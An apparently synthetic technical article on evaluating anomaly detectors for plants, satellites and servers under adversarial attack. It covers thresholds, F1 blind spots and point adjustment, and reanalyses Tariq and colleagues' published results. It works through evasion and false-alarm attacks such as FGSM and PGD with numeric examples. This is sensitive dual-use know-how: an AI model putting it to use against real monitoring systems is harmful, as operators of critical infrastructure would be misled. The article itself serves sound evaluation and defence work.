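# Evaluating Anomaly Detectors Under Attack: Score and Error Distributions Beyond Precision, Recall and F1

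## How does an anomaly detector reach an alarm, and how can an attacker change it?

Anomaly detection is the automated search for observations that depart from normal behaviour, such as a failing pump in a water plant, an intruder's traffic on a network, or a scratch on a manufactured part. Labelled anomalies are scarce, so many detectors learn from normal data alone. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Alves, Pinho and Gouveia, 2026) describes the usual design. A model approximates its input, an *anomaly score* measures how far the input is from that approximation, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a *threshold*, τ.

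Operators act on a detector's alarms, and researchers usually evaluate the detector by those alarms too, using metrics such as precision, recall and F1. An attacker who tampers with the input changes the score, but the alarm changes only if the score crosses the threshold τ.

### From error to score

The approximation comes from one of two kinds of model. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code; the difference between input and rebuilt copy is the *reconstruction error*. A forecasting model predicts the next value from recent ones, and the difference between forecast and observation is the *prediction error*, or residual. For an autoencoder with n input values, the usual score is the mean squared error:

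score(x) = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

where x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value of xⱼ.

Both designs assume that a model fitted to normal data will do worse on anomalies. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that this assumption can fail. A linear autoencoder in effect projects each input onto a flat surface through the training data. It reconstructs any point on that surface with zero error, however far the point lies from the training data. Some anomalies therefore score low even without an attack, and an attacker can try to craft inputs that fall in these low-error regions.

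A forecasting detector for sensors has a few more steps. In *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Deng and Hooi (2021) built a detector for water treatment plants that forecasts each sensor's reading from the recent readings of related sensors. The example below uses invented numbers to show how it scores one moment.

| Sensor | Forecast | Reading | Absolute error | Median error | Spread of errors | Normalised error |
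|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level (cm) | 80.0 | 83.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Inflow (litres/min) | 12.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Pressure (kPa) | 300 | 304 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The normalised error is the absolute error minus that sensor's median error, divided by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of its errors). Pressure has the largest raw error, but an error of 4 kPa is ordinary for that sensor. The tank level is the odd one out. Deng and Hooi take the largest normalised error as the score, here 5.0, on the grounds that a fault may affect a single sensor. With τ at 4.0, the detector raises an alarm. (Their detector also averages scores over neighbouring moments, because abrupt but normal changes produce sharp spikes in the error. The example leaves that step out.)

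Other detectors sum or average the errors. The score in *Multivariate Time-series Anomaly Detection via Graph Attention Network* (2020) sums a forecasting term and a reconstruction term over all sensors. The engine monitor in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) averages squared errors over every sensor and time step in a window. The average of the three normalised errors above is about 2.2, less than half the maximum, because the two quiet sensors pull the average down. Averaging over a long window has the same effect, since one bad reading among hundreds of good ones barely changes the mean. *FourStat* (Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for time series detectors.

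### Where the threshold comes from

The common rules all start from the scores of clean, normal data. Suppose the plant's engineers have 2,000 such scores from a validation set (data held back from training), with a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.7, a 99th percentile of 3.0 and a maximum of 4.0.

The simplest rule sets τ to the maximum validation score, so τ = 4.0. Deng and Hooi chose it to avoid adding another setting to tune. It gives no alarms on the validation data, but a single extreme reading there can permanently increase τ.

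A percentile is less affected by a single outlier. Setting τ at the 99th percentile gives a threshold of 3.0 and raises an alarm at about one clean moment in a hundred, or about 860 false alarms a day for a plant sampled every second. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses the 95th percentile, which accepts false alarms on roughly 5% of normal traffic. Published choices are not always explained. In *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024) point to a detector that sets τ at the 99.9th percentile without giving a reason.

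The mean plus three standard deviations gives a threshold of τ = 2.9. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives three as the common multiplier in control charts, while the engine monitor's example multiplier is 2.5. A lower multiplier causes more false alarms but fewer misses. If scores followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of clean scores would exceed the three-sigma threshold, but error scores often have a long upper tail. In the example, the threshold is below the 99th percentile, so more than 1% of clean scores exceed it.

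The remaining rule models that tail directly. *Peaks-over-threshold* starts from a preliminary cut-off u, fits a generalised Pareto distribution (a standard curve for extreme values) to the amounts by which scores exceed u, and reads off the level that normal scores should exceed with a chosen small probability α:

τ = u + (σ/ξ) · [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

Here p is the share of scores above u, σ is the scale of the fitted curve, and ξ is its shape. When ξ is close to zero, the formula reduces to τ = u + σ ln(p/α). *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 of them, and sets α to 0.01. With u = 2.6, σ = 0.5 and ξ near zero, those settings give the plant a τ of 2.95, which is practically the 99th percentile, so the fit adds little. The fit is useful when α is too small to measure by counting.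 For one false alarm in 10,000, the same curve gives τ = 5.25, which is beyond any score in the validation set and so depends entirely on the fitted shape being right.

Some researchers avoid the problem by picking τ with the labels of the test data, which no operator has.

### Grading the alarms

To grade a detector, an evaluator compares alarms with labels. A *true positive* (TP) is an anomaly that raises an alarm, and a *false positive* (FP) is a normal input that does. A *false negative* (FN) is a missed anomaly, and a *true negative* (TN) is a normal input that passes in silence. Then:

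- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalies that raise an alarm
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

If 50 of 1,000 moments are anomalous and a detector raises 60 alarms, 40 of them correct, its precision is 40/60 (0.67), its recall is 40/50 (0.80), and its F1 is 0.73. Accuracy is a poor measure when anomalies are rare. Correia and colleagues describe a detector that misses all 10 anomalies among 100 samples and still has 90% accuracy.

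These are *thresholded* metrics: they need only alarms and labels. They grade the model and the rule for τ together, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, point out. *Threshold-free* metrics use the scores themselves. The best known is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), as τ sweeps over all values. The area has a simple equivalent:

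AUROC = P(score of a random anomaly > score of a random normal input)

with ties counting half. If two anomalies score 5.0 and 3.4 and three normal inputs score 1.0, 2.0 and 3.6, the anomaly wins five of the six pairings and AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

Hadian and colleagues measured how much the rule for choosing τ can lower F1. They selected the time series in which some threshold on the detector's scores would have caught the anomalous event with no false positives, then let the standard rules choose τ. Average F1 under the three-standard-deviation rule ranged from 0.06 to 0.62, depending on the kind of anomaly. Peaks-over-threshold did better in every category, at 0.29 to 0.68, but still fell far short of what the scores allowed. A low F1 can therefore result from the choice of threshold, even when the scores separate normal from anomalous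 data well.

### What an attacker can do

Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, consider an attacker who has compromised a sensor, or the data link behind it, and can alter readings before they reach the model. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker lowers the score of an anomalous input so that it passes as normal. In a *false-alarm attack*, the attacker raises the score of a normal input, which wastes the operators' time and may teach them to ignore the system. *ROAST* (2026), a paper on training attack-resistant detectors, uses "evasion" differently, for any small change at the time of use that causes a wrong decision.

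Evaluators set a *perturbation budget*, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole input, and the test would be trivial. Tariq and colleagues rescale every sensor's readings to a standard deviation of 1 and let each reading change by at most 0.1. For a tank level with a standard deviation of 10 cm, that is at most 1 cm per reading.

In the plant, 1 cm is enough for evasion. Lower the level reading from 83.0 to 82.2 and the error falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the normalised error from 5.0 to 3.4. Whether the alarm disappears depends on the rule that set τ:

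| Rule for τ | τ | Alarm at 5.0 (untouched) | Alarm at 3.4 (attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean score | 4.0 | yes | no |
| 99th percentile | 3.0 | yes | yes |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 2.9 | yes | yes |
| Tail fit, one in 10,000 | 5.25 | no | no |

The attack moved the score by 1.6 in all four rows, and only one row registers it.

A false alarm is harder to cause by changing only the current reading. If a normal moment has a level error of 1.0 cm and a score of 1.0, an alarm at τ = 4.0 requires an error above 2.5 cm, but changing the reading by the permitted 1 cm raises the error only to 2.0 cm. However, the forecast depends on past readings, which the attacker may also alter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why this is so effective. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing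 each input by at most ε can shift the output by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit per input stays fixed. If the forecast is a weighted sum of 60 past readings with an average weight of 0.02, the attacker can shift it by 0.1 × 0.02 × 60 = 0.12 standard deviations, or 1.2 cm. Lowering the forecast by 1.2 cm and raising the current reading by 1 cm increases the error to 3.2 cm and the score to 5.4, without changing any reading by more than 1 cm.

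How easily an attacker can find such a combination depends on their access to the model. A *white-box* attacker knows the model and its parameters and can calculate how every input affects the score. A *black-box* attacker lacks this knowledge, and either sends queries and watches the responses or trains a substitute model and hopes that attacks on it also work on the real one; *VoteAlign* (2026) reviews both methods. Tariq and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that attackers have full knowledge of systems behind firewalls. White-box tests are still useful, because a detector that withstands only uninformed attackers relies on its parameters staying secret.

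### The two standard gradient attacks

White-box evaluations mostly rely on two methods, both developed for image classifiers. They use the gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes with each input value. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of full size: every input value moves by ε in whichever direction helps the attacker. For an anomaly detector with score S this becomes

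x′ = x + y · ε · sign(∇S(x))

with y = +1 for a normal input, to raise its score, and y = −1 for an anomaly, to lower it. The sign needs care. An attack that simply maximises a forecasting model's error pushes scores up, so it tests false alarms and leaves evasion untested.

For some linear models one step is already the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues had a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors, and FGSM took it to 99%. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and one long step can overshoot. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many short steps of size α, recalculates the gradient at each, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever it strays:

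xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + y · α · sign(∇S(xₜ))]

where Π is the pull back to within ε of the original input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. That is evidence about image classifiers, not a guarantee, and a detector that survives PGD may still fall to something else.

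PGD severely degrades undefended image detectors. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) tested it on PatchCore, a widely used defect detector, with a standard set of photographs of industrial products. The attack ran for 1,000 steps and could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 99.1% to 3.9%, far below the 50% of random scoring, because the attack raised the scores of normal images and lowered those of defective ones, nearly reversing the ranking.

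### Detectors under attack and detectors of attacks

A separate literature uses much of the same vocabulary for a different problem. There the target is a classifier, such as one that labels photographs, and the detector is an add-on that flags images doctored to fool the classifier. *VoteAlign* belongs to this literature, and so does *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers such add-ons from one network to another. A "positive" in this work is a doctored input, whereas in anomaly detection it is a fault or an intrusion, doctored or not. The attacks also differ, since those in *GraphRectify* must fool the classifier and evade the add-on at the same time. AUROCs from the two literatures are therefore not comparable.

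Occasionally, one system involves both problems. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) considers an autoencoder that monitors network traffic and an attacker who disguises malicious packets to get past it. It adds two detectors that look for traces of the disguise, on the assumption that the attacker does not know about them. Their success rate measures how visible the tampering is, but how far the tampering moved the autoencoder's scores must be measured separately, on the autoencoder.

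## What do precision, recall and F1 leave out?

A thresholded metric's formula determines how much score movement the metric misses, and F1's formula is short enough to work through in full.

### F1 from three numbers

Take N inputs, of which a share π are anomalies. Write r for recall and f for the false positive rate. The counts are then TP = πrN, FP = (1 − π)fN and FN = π(1 − r)N. Putting the definitions of precision and recall into F1 gives

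F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and putting in the three counts, N cancels:

F1 = 2πr / (πr + (1 − π)f + π)

This formula depends on the scores only through r and f, the shares of the two score distributions that lie above τ. How far a score lies from τ does not affect the result. Precision, πr / (πr + (1 − π)f), also depends only on π, r and f, and recall is just r.

The share of anomalies in the test set, π, strongly affects how bad an attack looks. Suppose a false-alarm attack on a perfect detector (r = 1, f = 0) raises f to 0.01. If 1% of the test inputs are anomalies, F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. If half are anomalies, F1 falls only to 0.995.

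### Two blind zones

Suppose 990 normal inputs score 0.2, 10 anomalies score 3, and the threshold τ is 1. An attacker raises the normal inputs' scores in stages without changing the anomalies' scores.

| Normal scores | Anomaly scores | r | f | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (untouched) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

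F1 does not reflect two kinds of score change here. One is a change that stops short of τ. The lift from 0.2 to 0.95 cuts the margin from 0.8 to 0.05, but F1 stays at 1. A little extra sensor noise could now set off hundreds of false alarms.

Precision, recall and F1 also don't measure how far scores move past τ. If the normal inputs score 1.1, the anomalies still score higher, so an engineer could restore perfect detection by raising τ to 2. If the normal inputs score 11, they all score higher than the anomalies, and any threshold low enough to catch the anomalies also flags every normal input. F1 is 0.02 in both cases, although changing the threshold can fix only the first detector.

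Evasion attacks can also lower an anomaly's score without changing precision, recall or F1. An anomaly whose score drops from 3 to 1.05 still raises an alarm, and once the score has dropped to 0.9, a further fall to 0.1 does not affect the metrics. When the attacker has suppressed the alarms for every anomaly, recall and F1 are both 0, and F1 stays at 0 however many false alarms the attacker then adds.

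Some evaluators try every threshold and report the highest F1, which Yang and colleagues describe as the upper limit under perfect tuning. In the example, this best F1 would be 1, 1, 1 and 0.02. It distinguishes 1.1 from 11, but at 1.1 it is still 1 even though the detector flags every input at its deployed threshold.

### Scores near the threshold

Real scores are spread out, so an attack usually pushes some of them across τ and leaves the rest on the same side. If the attack adds a small amount δ to every normal score, the new false alarms come from the inputs that were within δ below τ. Writing g(τ) for the density of normal scores at the threshold, the changes are approximately

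Δf ≈ δ · g(τ)

ΔF1 ≈ −δ · g(τ) · 2πr(1 − π) / (πr + (1 − π)f + π)²

The change in F1 is therefore proportional to both the size of the shift and the density of scores near τ. For example, three hypothetical detectors each score 10,000 moments, of which 100 are anomalous. Each catches 80 anomalies and raises 99 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.57. An attack then adds 0.1 to the score of every normal moment.

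| Normal scores within 0.1 below τ | False alarms after the attack | F1 after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 119 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 599 | 0.21 |

Ranked by the drop in F1, one detector looks immune and another fragile, yet the attack moved all their scores equally.

In *CCE*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the seemingly opposite complaint that F1 is too sensitive, because minor changes in the scores can change it sharply. Both complaints are right, because F1 changes only when scores cross τ, and it can then change a lot. In the example with 990 normal inputs, raising their scores by 0.15 (from 0.95 to 1.1) lowers F1 by 0.98, and raising them by a further 9.9 does not change it.

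Zhong and colleagues propose a metric that is Lipschitz continuous in the scores, so it can never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the scores. F1 lacks this property because an arbitrarily small change can move a score across the threshold τ. However, a Lipschitz metric can stay nearly constant while the scores change a lot, so a stable value is not evidence that the attack failed to change them.

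### False alarms or misses

A fall in F1 does not show what caused it, and different causes can leave an operator in very different situations. A detector that catches all of 100 anomalies with no false alarms has an F1 of 1. If an evasion attack hides 50 of the anomalies, F1 falls to 0.67. F1 also falls to 0.67 if a false-alarm attack triggers 100 false alarms without hiding any anomalies.

Reporting precision and recall separately distinguishes the two attacks in this case. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5 after the evasion attack, while precision is 0.5 and recall is 1 after the false-alarm attack. But precision is an awkward measure of false alarms because it also depends on how many anomalies the detector catches. Suppose a detector raises 80 correct alarms and 20 false ones, and an evasion attack removes 60 of the correct ones. Precision drops from 0.8 to 0.5, although the number of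 false alarms and the false positive rate, f, stay the same.

Precision, recall and F1 also leave out the timing of alarms. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *DQE*, compare two detectors whose false alarms have the same total duration. Both have an F1 of 0.13, but one detector's false alarms come in many scattered bursts, which would trigger more unnecessary interventions. An attack that split one long false alarm into dozens of short ones could multiply the work in the control room without changing F1.

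### Averaging over classes

Some evaluators compute a metric once for the anomalies and once for the normal inputs, and report the average. For recall, the normal class contributes the share of normal inputs that pass in silence, which is 1 − f, so

average recall = (r + 1 − f) / 2

Average recall is 0.5 for a detector that flags everything (r = 1, f = 1), one that flags nothing (r = 0, f = 0), and one that raises alarms at random. If average recall drops from 1 to 0.5 after an attack, the attacker may have silenced the detector completely or set it off on every input.

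Averaging F1 produces a different distortion. For 990 normal inputs and 10 anomalies:

| | Flags everything | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, anomalies | 1 | 0 |
| Recall, normal inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Average recall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1, anomalies | 0.02 | 0 |
| F1, normal inputs | 0 | 0.995 |
| Average F1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| F1 weighted by class size | 0.0002 | 0.985 |

Average F1 distinguishes the two failures, but it gives a middling score when every anomaly evades detection. Weighting the average by class size is worse, because a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.985 by handling the 990 normal inputs correctly. Reporting r and f for the anomaly alarms before any averaging solves this problem.

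### Point adjustment

Anomalies in time series usually last for many consecutive points, but plain F1 scores each point separately, so it can rank the wrong detector higher. In another example from Li and colleagues, a detector that finds only one anomaly but covers many of its points has an F1 of 0.33, while one that finds every anomaly but flags only a small part of each has an F1 of 0.05.

The best-known response is *point adjustment*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. The rationale, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that if the detector flags a single point in an anomalous segment, a human operator can examine the segment and identify the whole anomaly. *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector* (Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The evaluator thresholds the scores as usual, then flags every point in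 any labelled segment that contains at least one flagged point. Flags outside the segments stay as they are, and the evaluator computes F1 from the adjusted flags.

In terms of scores, a segment counts as detected exactly when its highest score exceeds τ:

adjusted recall = (total length of segments whose highest score exceeds τ) / (total length of all segments)

Adjusted recall depends only on the highest score in the segment. Suppose an anomaly lasts 100 points, all scoring 3, with a threshold of τ = 1, and an attacker pushes 99 of them down to 0.5. Plain recall falls from 100% to 1%, but adjusted recall stays at 100%. If the attacker then pushes the remaining point below the threshold, adjusted recall falls to 0%. Adjusted recall is also the same wherever in the segment the alarm occurs. With one reading a minute, an alarm on the last point reaches the operator 99 minutes after the anomaly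 began, and adjusted recall is still 100%.

The adjustment also raises precision, because it increases the number of correct alarms but not the number of false ones. Suppose the attacked detector raises 20 false alarms along with its 1 correct one. Without the adjustment, precision is 1/21, or 0.05, and F1 is 0.02. With it, the 1 correct alarm counts as 100, so precision is 100/120, or 0.83, and F1 is 0.91. *Navigating the Metric Maze* suggests computing precision before the adjustment, which would lower F1 here to 0.09.

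Long segments also make it easy to score well by luck. A detector that flags each point at random with probability q hits a segment of length L with probability 1 − (1 − q)^L. If q is 1% and the segment has 300 points, that probability is 95%. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores could appear as good as a state-of-the-art detector's after adjustment. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports an extreme case on WADI, a data set from a water distribution system, where a random detector that flagged only 0.17% of time points reached an adjusted F1 of 0.96. The random detector beat the best detector in the study on WADI and two other data sets.

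A high score for noise leaves little room for an attack to show up. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran random scores and six real detectors on 250 time series, allowing each its best threshold:

| Median over 250 series | Best real detector | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain F1 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Adjusted F1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

If an attack turned a good detector's output into pure noise, the detector would lose nearly all of its plain F1 on such data but only about a third of its adjusted F1.

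Detector papers differ on whether to report adjusted F1. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports it because one industrial fault often affects many consecutive readings. The paper acknowledges that adjusted F1 overestimates performance, and also reports plain F1 and a stricter variant that requires alarms on a minimum share of each anomalous segment. *RATFM* (2025) omits adjusted F1 because it often gives unrealistically high recall.

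### Tests with perturbed scores

Yang and colleagues tested how well metrics track a gradual loss of prediction quality. They started with predictions close to the true labels and degraded them in steps, flipping more labels and adding more noise to the scores, until the predictions were random. A good metric should fall at each step, so they computed the rank correlation between each metric and the quality level, which is 1 when the metric always falls as quality falls.

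| Metric | Rank correlation with quality | Mean for real detectors | Mean for random predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain F1 | 0.868 | 0.690 | 0.057 |
| Adjusted F1 | 0.653 | 0.842 | 0.433 |

Plain F1 does fairly well here because flipping labels moves individual points across the threshold, which is the kind of change F1 measures. The test includes little of the movement that F1 misses. The perturbations are also random, whereas an attacker chooses changes for their effect, so the correlation of 0.868 probably overstates how well F1 would follow a real attack. A rank correlation also checks only the order of the values, so a metric could get every step in the right order without measuring how far the scores moved.

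In a later survey, *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026) were less favourable to both metrics. They found plain and adjusted F1 highly vulnerable to perturbations of the scores. Adjusted F1 also varied a great deal and had an unstable baseline, and they strongly advise against relying on it. The variance makes sense because the adjustment can let one point decide the grade of a whole segment. If a test set contains a few long anomalies, a tiny change to one score can change adjusted F1 a lot, while large changes to hundreds of other scores may not change it at all.

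### Why alarm rates still matter

The case for thresholded metrics is that operators respond to alarms. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) assume in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* that users take every alarm at face value. Operators don't have the labels, so each alarm prompts an intervention, which takes resources. This is also an argument against point adjustment, which uses the labels to fill in alarms that the operator never received.

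The blind zones are less of a defect from the operator's point of view. Raising the normal scores from 0.2 to 0.95 causes no extra work that day. Raising them to 1.1 causes 990 false alarms, and so does raising them to 11. A summary of the scores alone would make the attack that raises them to 11 look far worse than the one that raises them to 1.1, although both create the same work for the operator.

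Scores can also understate an attack. In a plant sampled every second, a rise in f from 0.1% to 0.2% increases false alarms from about 86 to about 173 a day. If the extra alarms come from inputs that were already just below τ, the average score may hardly change. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish thresholded metrics, which reflect how well a system works in deployment, from metrics computed from the scores, which reflect how well the model itself tells normal from anomalous inputs.

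F1 summarises the operator's side poorly, though. Wagner and colleagues checked 37 metrics against nine requirements, such as giving a better grade for fewer false alarms or for an earlier alarm. Plain F1 meets three, and none of the 37 meets all nine. It is more useful to report r and f at the deployed threshold, before and after the attack, along with the number of separate alarms and the delay before the first correct one.

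The scores also show how close the detector came to failing. After the lift to 0.95, r is still 1 and f is still 0, so the detector still makes no errors. But the remaining margin is only 0.05, so an attacker with a slightly larger perturbation budget could trigger all 990 false alarms.

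## What did attacks on satellite and server detectors show?

In 2022, Tariq and colleagues attacked three published detectors, using data from satellites, a Mars rover and computer servers. They reported precision, recall and F1, but argued that an attack's impact shows mainly in the anomaly scores and prediction errors. Their results support this, partly because some F1 figures do not match their description of what the detectors did.

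### The detectors and the attacks

| Detector | Error behind the score | Test data | Anomalous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED | reconstruction | synthetic series | 1.10% |
| MTAD-GAT | forecast and reconstruction | MSL (Mars rover) | 10.27% |
| MTAD-GAT | forecast and reconstruction | SMAP (soil-moisture satellite) | 13.13% |
| MTAD-GAT | forecast and reconstruction | SMD (servers) | 4.16% |
| CLMPPCA | forecast | KOMPSAT-5 (Korean satellite) | 1.00% |

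CLMPPCA is the most practically important of the three, because the Korean Aerospace Research Institute (KARI) was using it to monitor KOMPSAT-5.

The attacks could change each standardised reading by up to 0.1. FGSM took one step and PGD took 40, each of size 0.1. Steps as large as the maximum allowed change can overshoot, so smaller steps might have done more damage than the study found.

For the black-box tests, Tariq and colleagues generated the attacks using a simpler substitute for each detector, such as a plain recurrent autoencoder in place of MSCRED. They assumed the attacker could get data to train the substitute from public sources or by probing the system, but acknowledge that an attacker may not be able to do this with a closed system.

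The study lists both evasion and false alarms as the attacker's goals, but its versions of FGSM and PGD maximise the model's error, so it mainly tests false alarms.

### Ten satellite subsystems with the same F1

Tariq and colleagues trained a separate CLMPPCA model for each of ten KOMPSAT-5 subsystems. Their results table gives prediction errors and leaves out F1 to save space, because F1 was 0.50 for every subsystem. The last column below is the error under the white-box PGD attack divided by the error without an attack.

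| Subsystem | No attack | FGSM, black-box | PGD, black-box | FGSM, white-box | PGD, white-box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.132 | 0.333 | 0.306 | 0.688 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.159 | 0.382 | 0.327 | 0.748 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 3.163 | 5.216 | 5.657 | 11.20 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.680 | 1.301 | 1.744 | 2.459 | 31.5 |
| 6 | 0.081 | 0.616 | 1.630 | 1.708 | 3.391 | 41.9 |
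| 7 | 0.028 | 0.115 | 0.206 | 0.246 | 0.430 | 15.4 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.098 | 0.139 | 0.201 | 0.231 | 15.4 |
| 9 | 0.043 | 0.724 | 1.105 | 1.303 | 1.798 | 41.8 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.191 | 0.249 | 0.314 | 0.555 | 5.2 |

The same attack multiplied the error by about 5 in one subsystem and by about 42 in another. White-box PGD increased the error more than twentyfold in five of the ten subsystems, and white-box FGSM did so in three, although the paper describes the increase as "up to twentyfold". Twentyfold is closer to the median increase under white-box PGD, which was 22-fold.

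F1 was 0.50 for all of these attacks, but the errors also show how much an attacker gains from a better method or better access to the model. With white-box access, PGD produced 1.1 to 2.3 times the error of FGSM. Without access to the model (black-box), PGD produced 45% to 66% of its white-box error, and at least 2.3 times the clean error. In subsystems 1 and 2, black-box PGD produced more error than white-box FGSM, so PGD's extra steps more than made up for the lack of access.

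The ratios depend on how small the clean error was, so a higher ratio doesn't always mean a larger increase in error. Subsystem 8 has a much higher ratio than subsystem 10 (15.4 against 5.2), but its error rose by only 0.22, compared with 0.45 for subsystem 10. The table doesn't give the thresholds or the normal spread of errors, so we can't tell how far past the threshold the errors went. It also gives only one figure per subsystem, so it doesn't show whether the attack affected normal and anomalous moments differently.

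The published F1 of 0.50 is puzzling. Tariq and colleagues explain that the attacked error was always above the threshold, which would mean an alarm at every moment. With 1% anomalies, constant alarms would give an F1 of 0.02. A detector that raised no alarms would have an F1 of 0.4975 averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, which is much closer to the published figure.

One possible explanation is that the attack raised the moving average used in CLMPPCA's threshold along with the errors, which may have stopped the detector from raising alarms. This is speculation, and it conflicts with a plot of one series that the paper cites as evidence of constant alarms. The paper also gives no F1 for CLMPPCA before the attack, so the size of the fall is unknown.

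CLMPPCA's developers, who included two of the study's three authors, reproduced the attacks on the deployed system, so the vulnerability was real whatever the explanation for the F1. At the time of publication, the system was offline while they and others at KARI looked for a defence.

### MSCRED's table and text disagree

The synthetic test series for MSCRED has 10,000 points, about 110 of them anomalous. According to Tariq and colleagues, both white-box attacks kept the anomaly score above the threshold throughout, so MSCRED flagged every point as anomalous. The first three rows below are their published figures, and the last two are calculated here from the 1.1% anomaly rate.

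| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, no attack | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Published, FGSM | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| Published, PGD | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| Flags everything | 0.011 | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Flags nothing, averaged over both classes | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.497 |

The published figures are far from those of a detector that flags everything and close, but not identical, to the class averages of one that flags nothing. A detector that flags nothing would have a class-averaged precision of 0.487 or 0.485 only if 2.6% or 3.0% of the evaluated points were anomalous. If the figures are instead for the anomaly class alone, MSCRED caught half the anomalous points and raised about 58 false alarms, which doesn't fit the text either.

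The row without an attack also suggests that the published recall was averaged over the two classes. Tariq and colleagues report in the appendix that MSCRED found three large anomalies and missed two small ones. If recall was 0.6 for the anomalies and 1 for the normal points, the class average is the published 0.800. However, ordinary recall would also be 0.800 if the three large anomalies contained 80% of the anomalous points.

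The cause of the mismatch is unknown. Tariq and colleagues posted only one version of the preprint, in August 2022, and its public record listed no correction as of September 2025.

The score plots are more informative than the table here. The pattern of scores under attack looked very similar to that during normal periods, so Tariq and colleagues concluded that adjusting the threshold would not be as effective.

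The black-box attacks did less damage, leaving F1 at 0.671 under FGSM and 0.655 under PGD. It is unclear whether these figures are also class averages.

### False alarms or misses on the rover data

For MTAD-GAT, the table gives F1 without precision or recall. On the MSL data, F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.719 under white-box FGSM and to 0.687 under white-box PGD. In the main text, Tariq and colleagues attribute the drop to a large number of false alarms, but in the appendix they write that MTAD-GAT predicted fewer anomalies under attack on the same data, and attribute the drop to misses.

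An F1 of 0.687 fits either account. The MSL test set has 73,729 points, of which about 7,570 are anomalous. If MTAD-GAT still caught all of them, it must have raised about 6,900 false alarms, for a total of about 14,500 alarms. If it raised no false alarms, it must have missed about 3,600 anomalous points and raised about 4,000 alarms in total. Many mixtures of false alarms and misses would also give 0.687.

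The same calculation is possible for all three data sets, assuming that the published figures are ordinary F1 for the anomaly class:

| Data | F1, no attack | F1, white-box PGD | False positive rate under PGD if nothing was missed | Recall under PGD if there were no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.950 | 0.687 | 10.4% | 52% |
| SMAP | 0.894 | 0.775 | 8.8% | 63% |
| SMD | 0.999 | 0.665 | 4.4% | 50% |

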